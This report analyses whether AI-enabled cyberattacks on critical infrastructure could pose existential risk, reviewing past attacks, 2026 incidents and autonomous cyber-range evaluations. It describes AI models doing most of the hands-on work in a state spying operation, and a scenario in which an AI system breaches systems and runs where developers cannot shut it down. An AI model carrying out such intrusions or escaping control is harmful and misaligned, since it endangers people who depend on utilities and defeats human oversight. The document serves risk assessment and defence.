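# Cybersecurity as an existential risk: AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure and the research they call for

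## What would make a cyberattack an existential risk?

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into computers or networks to steal from them, disrupt them or damage what they control. Most attackers want money or secrets, but a few want to stop something from working. Computers now run the equipment behind electricity, clean water and fuel, so an attacker who stops the right ones can black out a city. AI matters here because it can now find and exploit flaws in real-world software, as Halstead and Righetti (2026) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) point out in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. In the Axios news report *The Big One* (2026), seven former senior officials and security experts described what a major AI-enabled attack would look like, and several pointed to the vulnerability of utilities.

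A city losing power is a disaster but not an existential risk, and neither are most of the events people have in mind when they call a cyberattack catastrophic.

### Three different bars

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life early, or to destroy its potential drastically and for good. The introductory page *What are existential risks (x-risks)?* quotes his definition. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) adopts it and applies it strictly. A permanent worldwide tyranny would count whatever its death toll, but a disaster that killed most people would not if the survivors eventually recovered.

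Permanence is the hardest part of this definition for a cyberattack to meet, because utilities repair equipment and companies restore files from backups. An attack would have to cause damage from which nobody ever recovered, even in countries the attacker never touched.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to people on a global scale, whether or not the harm is permanent. *Global catastrophic risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a natural pandemic that kills hundreds of millions of people. Existential risks are the most severe risks in this category. A cyberattack could be a global catastrophe even if people recovered from it, but it would have to do serious harm in many countries. A blackout of the whole United States would be a national disaster, and would become a global one only if the harm spread abroad through trade, food supplies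 or war.

An existential risk factor would not itself end humanity's prospects but raises the probability of an event that would. The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* lists Ord's book as a source for the idea and also describes the opposite, a security factor, which makes such an event less likely. A risk factor doesn't have to cause a minimum amount of damage. Climate change might sharpen political tensions and so hasten a nuclear or biological war. Similarly, an intrusion that damaged nothing could qualify if it gave the wrong people a dangerous AI system. This is the easiest standard to meet in principle and the hardest to check, because the evidence has to cover both the attack and whatever the attack makes more likely. Almost anything meets it by some tiny amount, so a claim that cyberattacks are a risk factor means little without an estimate of the increase.

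### A scale of harm

A local outage is the least severe outcome. In 2015, hackers cut power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine for some hours, according to *Fighting AI with AI to keep the lights on* in Sandia Lab News, from a US national laboratory. *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (2026) calls it the first documented attack of its kind to cause a large-scale blackout.

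The next level of damage is about $10 billion, and the best example is NotPetya, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that Russia released in 2017. It wiped disks in Ukraine and then in companies around the world. The usual estimate of its damage is less certain than it seems. Halstead and Righetti rely mainly on a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues, who added up the reported losses of eight firms outside Ukraine and got $1.8 billion. Crosignani's team then compared companies in those firms' supply chains with similar companies that had no such link, and found a further $7.3 billion in lost revenue downstream. The total is $9.1 billion, or about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars.

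That study left out governments and every Ukrainian company, although Ukraine had three quarters of the infections. Halstead and Righetti correct for this gap and estimate a total of roughly $17 billion. But revenue that one firm loses may go to a rival or arrive later, in which case society has lost less than the firms' accounts suggest. A cruder method starts from the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that the worm cost 0.5% of the country's GDP, then scales the cost per infection by each affected country's income. It gives only $2.6 billion. The $10 billion figure is therefore uncertain, with a plausible range of about $3 billion to $17 billion.

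A single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, with no attacker involved, stopped flights, surgeries and bank transactions and cost over $5 billion, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Some researchers already call harm on roughly this scale "catastrophic". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, sets its catastrophic level of economic harm at $20 billion a year. One participant objected that present-day attacks involving AI already cost far more than that, which would make every year catastrophic by the study's definition.

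No recorded cyberattack has credibly caused $100 billion in damage. Published damage estimates for SoBig and MyDoom, two worms from before 2005, are $65 billion and $67 billion, but Halstead and Righetti regard such numbers as unreliable. For SoBig alone, estimates cited at one congressional hearing ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Examples at the $100 billion level are therefore hypothetical. WannaCry, a 2017 worm, contained an accidental kill switch that halted it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers tried to confine the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think that worst-case versions of the two could have cost on the order of $100 billion. For the power grid, GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* equates this level of damage to a week without electricity for about 100 million people, or some 700 million person-days of outage.

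Even a $100 billion loss is only about a third of one per cent of annual US output. Above that level, money is not a very useful measure of harm. It is misleading for smaller losses too, because the same loss hurts a Ukrainian more than someone in a richer country, a problem Halstead and Righetti acknowledge in their own estimates.

Excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without the event, are the natural measure of mass death across countries. The Black Death killed roughly 10% of the world's population and, as the EA Forum entry notes, did not obviously affect humanity's long-term potential. No cyberattack has come anywhere near that toll. The catastrophic cyberattack people usually imagine causes a long blackout that also disrupts water, food and hospitals. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the United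 States in 2030 with electricity, banks, fuel, flights and phones all failing together while hospitals run down their backup power. This scenario is frightening, but it is limited to one country.

Permanent collapse, in which survivors never rebuild or no one survives, has no historical example. The obvious objection to a cyberattack causing one is that society would recover. An anonymous comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* compares attacks by AI agents to earthquakes, which are large and impossible to stop entirely but "likely recoverable if we prepare". This is an opinion with no model behind it, but the reasoning holds up because an attack on computers leaves most people, farmland, buildings and knowledge intact. It fails if an outage lasts so long that the people who would rebuild die.

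### From the office network to the pump

Critical infrastructure means the systems that a society's basic functions depend on, such as electricity, water, communications, fuel, transport and hospitals. A company that runs one of these has office information technology for email, billing and payroll. It also has operational technology, the computers and networks that run physical equipment. Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs) control much of that equipment, such as valves, pumps and switches. A PLC at a waterworks might read the level in a tank and start a pump when the level drops. An attacker can steal customer records from the office systems, but to stop the water they have to reach the PLC or the computers operators use to control it.

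An attack often starts in the office network, because that is where the email and internet connections are. The intruder gets in with a stolen password, a deceptive message or an exploit. An exploit is code or a method that takes advantage of a security flaw, called a vulnerability. The intruder then quietly learns the layout of the network and collects permissions that give access to more of it.

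The intruder then looks for a way from the company's IT network into its operational technology (OT), a step specialists call the IT-OT pivot. Careful companies separate the two networks, but seldom completely, because managers want production data and suppliers want to do maintenance remotely. Once inside the OT network, the intruder has to learn what each controller does, what the operators would notice and which protective devices would activate. This takes engineering knowledge as much as hacking skill. Only then can the intruder send commands that do physical harm, perhaps along with measures that slow the operators' recovery. Every stage takes time and gives the defenders a chance to catch the intruder.

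*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) builds two of its scenarios on this crossing, both with highly capable state-level attackers. The smaller scenario concerns a regional American utility with about 500,000 customers. In the larger, about 1 million customers lose power. The attackers in the larger scenario want to be able to inflict billions of dollars in direct losses and shake public confidence in some future crisis, without doing so much damage that retaliation would be certain. An analysis that considers only what is technically possible would miss this self-imposed limit.

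### Why electricity is the usual test case

In Sandia Lab News, Alex Haddad, who manages grid security research at Sandia, takes the view that none of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors listed by the US Department of Homeland Security could function without reliable power. Haddad explains that electricity is needed to deliver water to homes, run communication networks and pump fuel at petrol stations. Without it, lorries can't refuel, so goods stop moving, and the food already in shops and warehouses spoils without refrigeration. Hospitals, police and fire services suffer as well.

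For the first hours or days of a blackout, hospitals can run on generators and water towers can keep supplying water. But those reserves run out, so the length of a blackout matters as much as its extent.

When one line or power station in a grid drops out, its load shifts onto others, which may overload and drop out too. This is called a cascading failure, and the term also covers the spread of failures from electricity to water, fuel and communications. Those failures can then make power harder to restore, since crews need fuel and working radios to restart the grid.

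The worst plausible blackout is therefore a convenient upper bound on the harm from attacking a single system. If it would not end humanity's prospects, an attack on water or fuel alone very probably would not either, because a long blackout includes much of the damage from both. This inference is weaker for attacks on several systems or many countries at once, and it does not apply to harm that does not involve infrastructure.

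### Who could do it: OC1 to OC5

Much of the argument depends on how many people could carry out a given attack. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, defined a scale of five operational capacity levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report on protecting AI companies from theft. The table condenses the definitions, which Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*.

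| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies; also insiders |
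| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few top priorities of the most capable states |

The levels are thresholds on a continuum, and each includes the capacities of those below it. They classify operations rather than organisations, since a leading state can run more than 100 operations a year at OC4 but only a handful at OC5. Operations at OC4 and OC5 also require resources that money alone cannot buy quickly, such as legal cover and infrastructure built up in advance.

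The scale makes it possible to describe uplift concretely, as the extra success an attacker has with AI compared with the same attacker without it. If an AI system lets ten criminals do what used to take a hundred government specialists, it has moved OC3 attackers up to OC4. States at the top may gain less, since some of them can already do serious damage. According to a U.S. threat assessment cited by RAND, several foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt critical infrastructure in the United States. These states hold back largely because they fear the response, but that fear may not deter smaller groups. Attackers at the lower levels have been willing to launch large attacks before, when the necessary skill was easier to acquire. Halstead and Righetti report that from 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems.

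### Three routes to catastrophe

Cyberattacks entered the literature on global risks through several kinds of writing. In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's published "Business Blackout", a scenario of an attack on the American grid. *Electric Grid Cyberattack*, a more recent post on the forum LessWrong, builds its own cases of $100 billion or more on that scenario. In 2019 Claire Zabel wrote on the EA Forum about information security careers as a way to reduce global catastrophic risks. A master's thesis at Aalborg University, *To What Extent Can Cyberattacks Constitute a Global Catastrophic Risk?* (2021), addressed the question directly, and a research agenda followed in 2023. These works do not all address the same danger. An attack could lead to catastrophe in three quite different ways.

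Loss of infrastructure is the most direct way a cyberattack could cause an existential catastrophe. An attacker would take down electricity or several essential systems together, the outage would outlast reserves, and people would die from lack of water, food and medical care. The attack itself would have to cause nearly all the damage, so the risk depends on how far a blackout could spread, how long repairs would take, and whether the affected societies could recover.

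A cyberattack would need far less technical success to trigger a nuclear war. An intrusion into missile-warning or nuclear command systems might lead a government to believe it was under attack. A state might also respond to a destructive blackout with military force, and the conflict could then escalate. In either case, the cyberattack would be an existential risk factor, and most of the harm would come from how governments responded. GovAI judges, however, that the prospect of retaliation or escalation significantly limits the willingness of top-tier states to attack the grid outside an active conflict.

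A cyberattack could also pose an existential risk by releasing a powerful AI system from its developers' control. An attacker might steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. RAND explains that the thief would then need only computing power and knowledge of the model's design to use it without restrictions or monitoring. An AI system might also carry out the breach itself and end up running where its developers cannot shut it down. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts such events by severity and persistence into deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. It uses economic impact as a stand-in for severity, which is reasonable for accidents but much less informative about extinction. Persistence is more relevant, because permanence distinguishes existential catastrophes from all others. The weight this route deserves also depends on whether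 developers will build AI systems far more capable than people before anyone knows how to keep them under control, a premise from outside cybersecurity. A reader who rejects that premise can still worry about theft, but mainly because a stolen model would make the other two routes easier.

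## What have attacks on infrastructure done so far, and what has AI added?

Hackers have been using computers to break physical equipment since at least 2009, so the fear of a catastrophic attack on infrastructure can be checked against past attacks. By November 2026, cyberattacks had wrecked centrifuges, caused a fuel shortage and blackouts that lasted hours, and spoiled several hundred supermarkets' worth of food, but they had not caused mass deaths. AI appears in the record only from around 2024, and for most of the best-known incidents of 2026, no investigator has said publicly that the attackers used it.

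### The record before AI

Seven operations come up again and again in writing about infrastructure attacks.

| Operation | Target | Preparation | Physical effect | Duration | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stuxnet, about 2009–10 | Uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran | Years | Roughly 1,000 centrifuges wrecked | Months to replace them | Not public |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Three regional electricity companies | At least six months | About 230,000 customers without power | Up to six hours | No reliable figure |
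| Ukraine, December 2016 | One substation near Kyiv | Months | About a fifth of Kyiv's supply lost | About an hour | No reliable figure |
| Triton, 2017 | Safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant | About three years | Two emergency shutdowns | Days | Not public |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Ukrainian businesses, then firms worldwide | At least ten weeks | Wiped computers halted ports and factories | Days to weeks | $3 billion to $17 billion |
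| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Office systems of a US fuel pipeline | About a week | Pipeline stopped; petrol ran short in the south-east | About five days | $4.4 million ransom, plus lost business |
| Volt Typhoon, exposed 2023 | US water, energy and other networks | At least five years | None known | None | Not public |

The Ukrainian blackouts were short compared with the time the attackers spent preparing them. In 2015 Russian hackers spent at least six months inside the electricity companies' systems before opening the circuit breakers remotely, and customers had power again within six hours. The blogger Hammer, who works from government advisories and testimony, puts the number of customers affected at 230,000. If each customer was a household of three, the blackout came to about 170,000 person-days at most, roughly one four-thousandth of the 700 million person-days that GovAI equates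 with $100 billion of damage. In 2016 the attackers used software that could send the switching commands by itself, and the outage was even shorter.

Stuxnet did more lasting damage. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has confirmed this. The worm drove centrifuges at harmful speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) points out that its makers had an unusually forgiving task, because no particular centrifuge had to break on any particular day. An army that wants the power out at the moment its troops cross a border needs its attack to work on schedule.

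Triton is the most alarming of these attacks, though its effect was small. Safety controllers shut a plant down before a fire, explosion or toxic release, so an intruder who disables them removes the workers' last automatic protection. The Triton intruders reached these controllers, but their software seems to have triggered the protective shutdown by mistake. A better-written program might have left the plant running without protection. The US Treasury later sanctioned a Russian state research institute over the attack.

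Criminals broke into Colonial Pipeline through an old remote-access account protected only by a password, then encrypted the company's business systems. They never touched the pipeline, but Colonial shut it down as a precaution. Hammer describes a similar case from February 2020, in which ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) spread from a US gas company's offices to the computers its operators used to monitor the pipeline. The PLCs kept working, but the company could no longer see what they were doing and stopped operations for about two days. Even an attacker with no interest in the physical process can cause a shutdown if the owner no longer trusts the computers.

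The FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, reported in 2024 that a group of Chinese state hackers, which American investigators call Volt Typhoon, had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. Nobody has reported physical damage, so this case provides evidence about the group's access and intent but little evidence about what it could have broken.

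Most attacks on American utilities have taken much less effort. In November 2023, hackers affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guards took over a controller that still had its factory password at a pumping station outside Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. They compromised at least 75 devices of the same make across the country, including at least 34 at water and wastewater systems. In January 2024, a pro-Russian group guessed its way into a control screen in Muleshoe, Texas, and a water tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes. Hammer finds that every confirmed incident at an American water plant, pipeline or power facility began with a weakness of this kind, such as a shared password or a remote login left open. No attacker has blacked out the US grid or delivered contaminated water to an American tap.

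### Difficulty, restraint or lack of motive?

There are three competing explanations for why the damage has been so limited, and each implies a different effect from AI. If attacks on infrastructure are hard, AI that makes them easier should lead to more damage. If capable states hold back because they fear retaliation, better tools will change little until a war begins. If most hackers don't want to destroy things, the amount of damage depends more on how many people want to cause it than on how many are able to.

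Bahrami and colleagues argue that attacks have been limited mainly by their difficulty, which they attribute to human limits: how fast analysts can study a target, how quickly operators can write exploits, how many campaigns a team can run at once, and how soon it can replace a tool that defenders have discovered. They also draw on the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer's "subversive trilemma", in which speed, intensity and control work against each other. A hurried attacker has less time to learn the target, so the effect tends to be weaker or less predictable. An attacker who wants a large and precise effect has to stay hidden for longer, and a routine software update during that time can disrupt the plan.

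There is also good evidence that attackers restrain themselves. Volt Typhoon had years of access and didn't use it, which is hard to explain by difficulty alone. Governments also have a reason other than fear to keep quiet about their cyber weapons. Revealing one to deter an enemy shows the enemy what to repair, so the weapon loses its value as a threat. Bahrami and colleagues call this the signalling paradox.

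Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is the best available test of what cyberattacks on infrastructure can do, because it removed most of the reasons for restraint. Russia was already at war with its target, wanted to disable its energy and communications, and had blacked out parts of the same grid twice before. According to Bahrami and colleagues, its opening cyberattacks were nonetheless limited in scale and Ukraine recovered quickly. Most later attacks had little effect, and Russian hackers turned to gathering intelligence for missile and drone strikes. The difficulty of such attacks probably explains a good part of these poor results. Russia may have held back in the first days because it could use missiles instead, or because it expected to be running the grid itself within weeks, but neither reason explains why the attacks it attempted later did so little.

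Cyberattacks have worked better when the attacker was far stronger than its target. Bahrami and colleagues cite Russia's war with Georgia in 2008, the American campaign against Islamic State's online operations in 2016, and the US operation in Venezuela, during which Caracas briefly lost power. Soldiers still did the decisive work in these cases. The sources disagree about the Caracas outage, because Hammer counts only the two Ukrainian attacks as confirmed cases of hackers cutting electricity.

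Lack of motive explains the behaviour of criminals best, since a ransomware gang needs a victim that can pay and national attention makes its business harder. It explains much less about groups such as the one at Muleshoe, whose members plainly wanted to do harm but only made a water tank overflow. They were more likely limited by their skill or by a lack of access to anything more important.

How much AI adds depends on the attacker, and it should make the most difference to people who already want to cause damage but lack the ability.

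Bahrami and colleagues argue that AI could make repairable damage effectively permanent if automated attacks arrive faster than engineers can restore service. This would be one answer to the objection that societies repair their utilities. But no attacker has yet sustained attacks at that pace, and utilities can often escape them by disconnecting the equipment and running it by hand. The scenario is most worrying where manual operation is impossible or nobody remembers how to do it.

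### Where AI use is on record

Early evidence suggested that AI gave real attackers only modest help. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft closed accounts belonging to hackers linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. The companies judged that the models had provided "only limited, incremental capabilities", such as research, translation and help with scripts. A year later, Google's security researchers found that AI let attackers work faster and in greater volume, but saw no new kind of attack.

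In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed a much more automated operation by a group it called GTG-1002 and attributed to the Chinese state. The group used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work, at times sending several requests a second. Nobody has reported physical damage from the operation. The account comes from one company describing its own product, and Hammer notes that Anthropic published no technical traces for outsiders to check and that nobody independent has confirmed the figures. Anthropic also admitted that Claude sometimes invented login details, which is a serious handicap for an unsupervised attacker. An AI-assisted intrusion at a Mexican water utility failed in January 2026.

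In August 2026, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, relayed a Bloomberg report that state-sponsored Chinese hackers using AI could now launch more than twice as many attacks as before. The Taiwanese researchers behind the finding saw the groups mostly using DeepSeek, a Chinese model that is cheap to run and refuses fewer malicious requests, and sometimes American models. This suggests that a group can get useful help without access to the strongest systems. The finding doesn't cover how many attacks succeeded or what they damaged, so the effect of the increase is unclear. The extra attacks might do no harm if they fail against well-defended networks, but they could do a lot if they target utilities that still use factory passwords.

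The best official evidence that attackers are using AI to prepare attacks on infrastructure is a 19 August 2026 advisory from five American agencies, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). The agencies state as fact that attackers are using AI to write scripts that read and change the memory of Siemens controllers, and are disguising the scripts as ordinary monitoring software. The main targets are American factories, energy and water companies, chemical plants, food producers and commercial buildings.

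The agencies judge that the attackers are "likely" carrying out reconnaissance, testing their methods and preparing to disrupt operations later. They report no destruction from this activity and name no attacker. They also write that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required", but they give no before-and-after figures, so the size of the reduction is unknown. The attackers clearly had help from sources other than AI too, since the scripts build on free software libraries and the flaws were already public.

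Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial security, finds the preparations alone worrying. He told Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*, that the activity was "the first half of an effects operation" and that the second half takes little work. He may be right about a small plant, where write access to one controller can stop a pump, but the Ukrainian examples suggest a regional blackout takes more work.

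Other specialists describe the change in similar terms. In *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026), Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks explains that attackers once had to buy the target device or study its manuals, and that AI now shortens that work. This would reduce the engineering knowledge needed for the last stage of an attack. None of the specialists Sabin interviewed offered a measurement of the change either.

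Most of this evidence depends on someone having seen the attacker use AI. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic caught attackers among the customers of their own services. No such company is watching when someone runs an open-weight model on a private server, and Hammer notes that no court case or government advisory has yet proved that a named attacker does this. The confirmed cases are therefore probably an undercount, though nobody can say by how much.

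### Water systems and a power station in July 2026

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began in February 2026, led to the largest run of attacks on controllers so far. The same five agencies, with the US military's Cyber National Mission Force and the Treasury, described the campaign in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Since at least March, a group of Iranian-affiliated hackers had been disrupting controllers in local government, water and energy. A few victims had their operations disrupted and lost money. The controllers were poorly protected and on the open internet, so the hackers could connect to them with the manufacturers' own programming software.

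Their actions once inside were more serious. At one victim, they loaded an altered program that preserved the equipment's normal functions but overrode the instructions that kept it within safe limits. Elsewhere, they disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could become unsafe without warning. This resembles Triton's approach, but the targets are far easier to reach.

Four days after the agencies updated that advisory, attackers struck water systems across the United States. NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) reports that an operator in Braham, Minnesota, found that the treatment plant's pump had stopped. The city's roughly 1,700 residents drew on a storage tank until workers restored the flow within a couple of hours by controlling the pump by hand. Clayton County, near Atlanta, briefly told people to boil their water after a pumping station failed. Robert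 Lee, who heads the industrial security firm Dragos, told NPR he couldn't recall "this many targets at once with operational impact".

Minnesota's government confirmed that the attack affected more than 30 of its water systems, according to The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026). The effects varied widely. Braham's plant went offline, Plymouth lost cellular contact with two water towers and several sewage pumping stations but ran them manually, and South St. Paul maintained its services throughout. State officials were still working out how many systems had been disrupted at all. Nationally, the FBI confirmed attacks in at least seven states, while Greig reports at least 12. The frequently quoted total of more than 100 facilities appears in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter and is less well supported than the state's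 count.

Iran is the leading suspect. The timing and methods fit, and several current and former officials pointed to Iran. But in late July Minnesota's investigators could not yet say whether one attacker was responsible for all the incidents, and neither state nor federal officials had publicly linked them to the Iranian campaign.

The case for AI involvement is weaker still. It rests on the Siemens advisory three weeks later, which concerns similar equipment but attributes nothing to the people who attacked the water systems. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank whose analysis the newsletter summarises, makes a plausible economic argument for AI involvement: each small utility serves too few people to justify much work by a human hacker, but AI that automates the search and the break-in would make it practical to attack large numbers of them in parallel. Even so, hackers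 compromised at least 75 controllers in 2023 by trying a factory password, and a list of exposed devices and a simple script would explain much of what happened in July.

There is less evidence about the British case. The Telegraph reported in August that Iranian-backed hackers had broken into a power station in the United Kingdom and caused a four-day shutdown in July, with no effect on the wider electricity supply. If the report is right, the plant was down for much longer than the Ukrainian blackouts lasted. Sabin notes that neither the type of power station nor the devices involved are public. The shutdown would be far less serious if a small generator stayed off while its owner inspected the controls than if the hackers damaged a large plant. Mueller had "medium confidence" that the same attackers were behind the British and American incidents. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter attributed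 this view to "experts", but Sabin's article attributes it only to Mueller. The newsletter also presents the shutdown as a case of suspected AI use, though Sabin's account of it contains no evidence that the intruders used AI.

### Seven hundred sets of refrigerators

The most disruptive attack of the year came overnight on 11 October 2026. Hackers changed the defrost settings on commercial refrigerators and freezers at about 700 French sites, mostly supermarkets, but also butchers, a slaughterhouse and food factories. Some units reached 50°C, and at least 15 fires broke out across the country. The manager of a supermarket near Bordeaux thought the attack there had begun at about 11 p.m. Nobody noticed until a delivery driver arrived at 4 a.m. and found the stockroom flooded by sprinklers that the heat had set off, according to ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack*.

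Retailers put the losses at tens of millions of euros, or tens of thousands of euros a site. Shops threw away large amounts of food, but France did not run short of it, and some stores reopened before investigators had found the cause. The hackers also attacked several small hydroelectric plants at the same time, which drew less attention than the spoiled food but is more relevant to blackouts. French officials called the effects on the plants moderate.

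On 9 November the French government blamed the attack on Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Shahid Kaveh is another name for CyberAv3ngers, the group behind the 2023 attacks on American water controllers (Martin, 2026, *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*). The evidence included traces of Farsi, a resemblance to the unit's earlier break-ins, and servers that the unit had also used to search for other industrial equipment. A propaganda channel linked to the unit had publicised the attack by 13 October. This is a much stronger attribution than anyone has offered for the American water attacks, though outsiders can't verify all of it. Microsoft had privately reached the same conclusion at least two weeks before France did, according to Reuters' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*. Iran denies involvement.

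Nobody has produced evidence that AI played a part, and the attackers may not have needed it. The refrigeration controllers were accessible over the internet, and the Danish manufacturer Danfoss said the affected ones were old models with outdated firmware. Two months earlier, researchers at the security firm Claroty had found flaws in a related product, which Danfoss had fixed, but apparently not in versions it no longer supported. Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems* quotes Kevin Tellier, an engineer at the French security company Synacktiv, as saying "a 15-year-old kid could have done this". He also pointed to central management systems, which save retailers money by letting them control many refrigerators from one place, but also let an intruder do the same.

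The unit's history also makes it hard to attribute its progress to AI. French investigators found that it had possessed scripts for controlling Siemens and Rockwell equipment since June 2024 (La Nouvelle Tribune, *La France accuse l'Iran d'avoir saboté les frigos de 700 supermarchés*, 2026). In April 2026 it scanned Schneider Electric industrial systems on a massive scale, including in France. No agency has said that the unit was behind the Siemens activity in the August advisory. If it was, AI would have given it a faster way to do something it could already do.

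In three years the unit went from compromising 75 controllers in the United States to hitting about 700 sites in one night. The direct disruption at each site still lasted only hours, though spoiled stock and repairs followed. The attack reached so many sites largely because many supermarkets had bought the same equipment and exposed it in the same way. Electricity networks also buy controllers from a small number of manufacturers, but they have protective devices, backup lines and control rooms staffed around the clock. The French attack shows how widely a simple method can spread, but because of these safeguards it is poor evidence of how severely that method could disrupt a power grid.

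In August, refrigerators broke down at half a dozen or more shops on American military bases. Reuters reports that the Pentagon suspects a cyberattack, possibly by Iran, but has not completed its investigation. Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026), the industrial security team of a Russian antivirus company, describes an earlier attack on an Israeli food-processing plant in which a refrigeration unit failed.

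A second wave of attacks hit more than 100 businesses in at least 11 European countries in early November. It affected British meat suppliers and three sites of France's national blood service, where staff had to move some of the blood to other cold stores. The French report does not cover this wave, and no government has said who was responsible. Iran is an obvious suspect, but by then people across Europe had read how easy the October attack was, and anyone who could find the same controllers online could have tried to repeat it.

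## What can AI systems do in attack tests?

Investigators of real attacks seldom learn how much of the work AI did. In a test, researchers choose the model, decide what it starts with and record the commands it sends. Scores on these tests have risen very quickly. By autumn 2026, the best models could take over a small simulated company network without human help, and in one laboratory they moved a real robotic arm. But in most of the tests, nobody was trying to stop the models.

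### How a cyber range works

The simplest hacking test is a puzzle called capture the flag. Researchers plant a weakness in a program or website, and the model has to exploit it to retrieve hidden text. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, no model could solve expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them.

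A puzzle tests one skill at a time, while a real intrusion can involve dozens of steps across many machines. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute moved on to cyber ranges because puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented defenders who monitor their networks.

A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or AI systems attempt attacks without harming real systems. Researchers at AISI build ranges in which computers, services and vulnerabilities form a chain that an intruder has to work through in order. The model starts with limited access to the network and works alone, using the results of each command to choose the next, until it finishes the chain or reaches its limit on tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). The researchers then count the steps it completed.

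This design makes the attack easier than a real one. The range skips the initial break-in, and its builders have made sure that a route to the end exists, which no real attacker can count on. AISI's ranges also had no active defenders or security tools, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. A model could therefore try one noisy method after another until something worked, while a real intruder who gets noticed can quickly lose months of preparation.

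Infrastructure adds its own difficulties. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2026) contrasts the controlled environments of AI security research with the plants operators run, which work continuously, mix old and new equipment, and have processes where a late response is dangerous. An attacker in such a plant may find that equipment doesn't behave as its manual describes, and may not get a second try if a controller crashes. The same conditions also make defense harder, since a waterworks can't easily stop to install updates.

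### The 32-step network attack

AISI's main range, called "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network. The attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

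Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. A model that finishes three times out of ten could have a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, so some of the rise from three to six may be luck. The evidence for the rise from no completions to several is much stronger, because more than one model has now achieved it. The averages can also overstate progress. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 16 has done less than half the work.

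Scores also depend on how much is spent on each attempt. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit. An attacker who paid for more tokens would probably get better results than the published ones.

In July the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the best closed models. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, which the agencies had considered the most capable open-weight model in June. By then four publicly available closed models had completed the range, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts.

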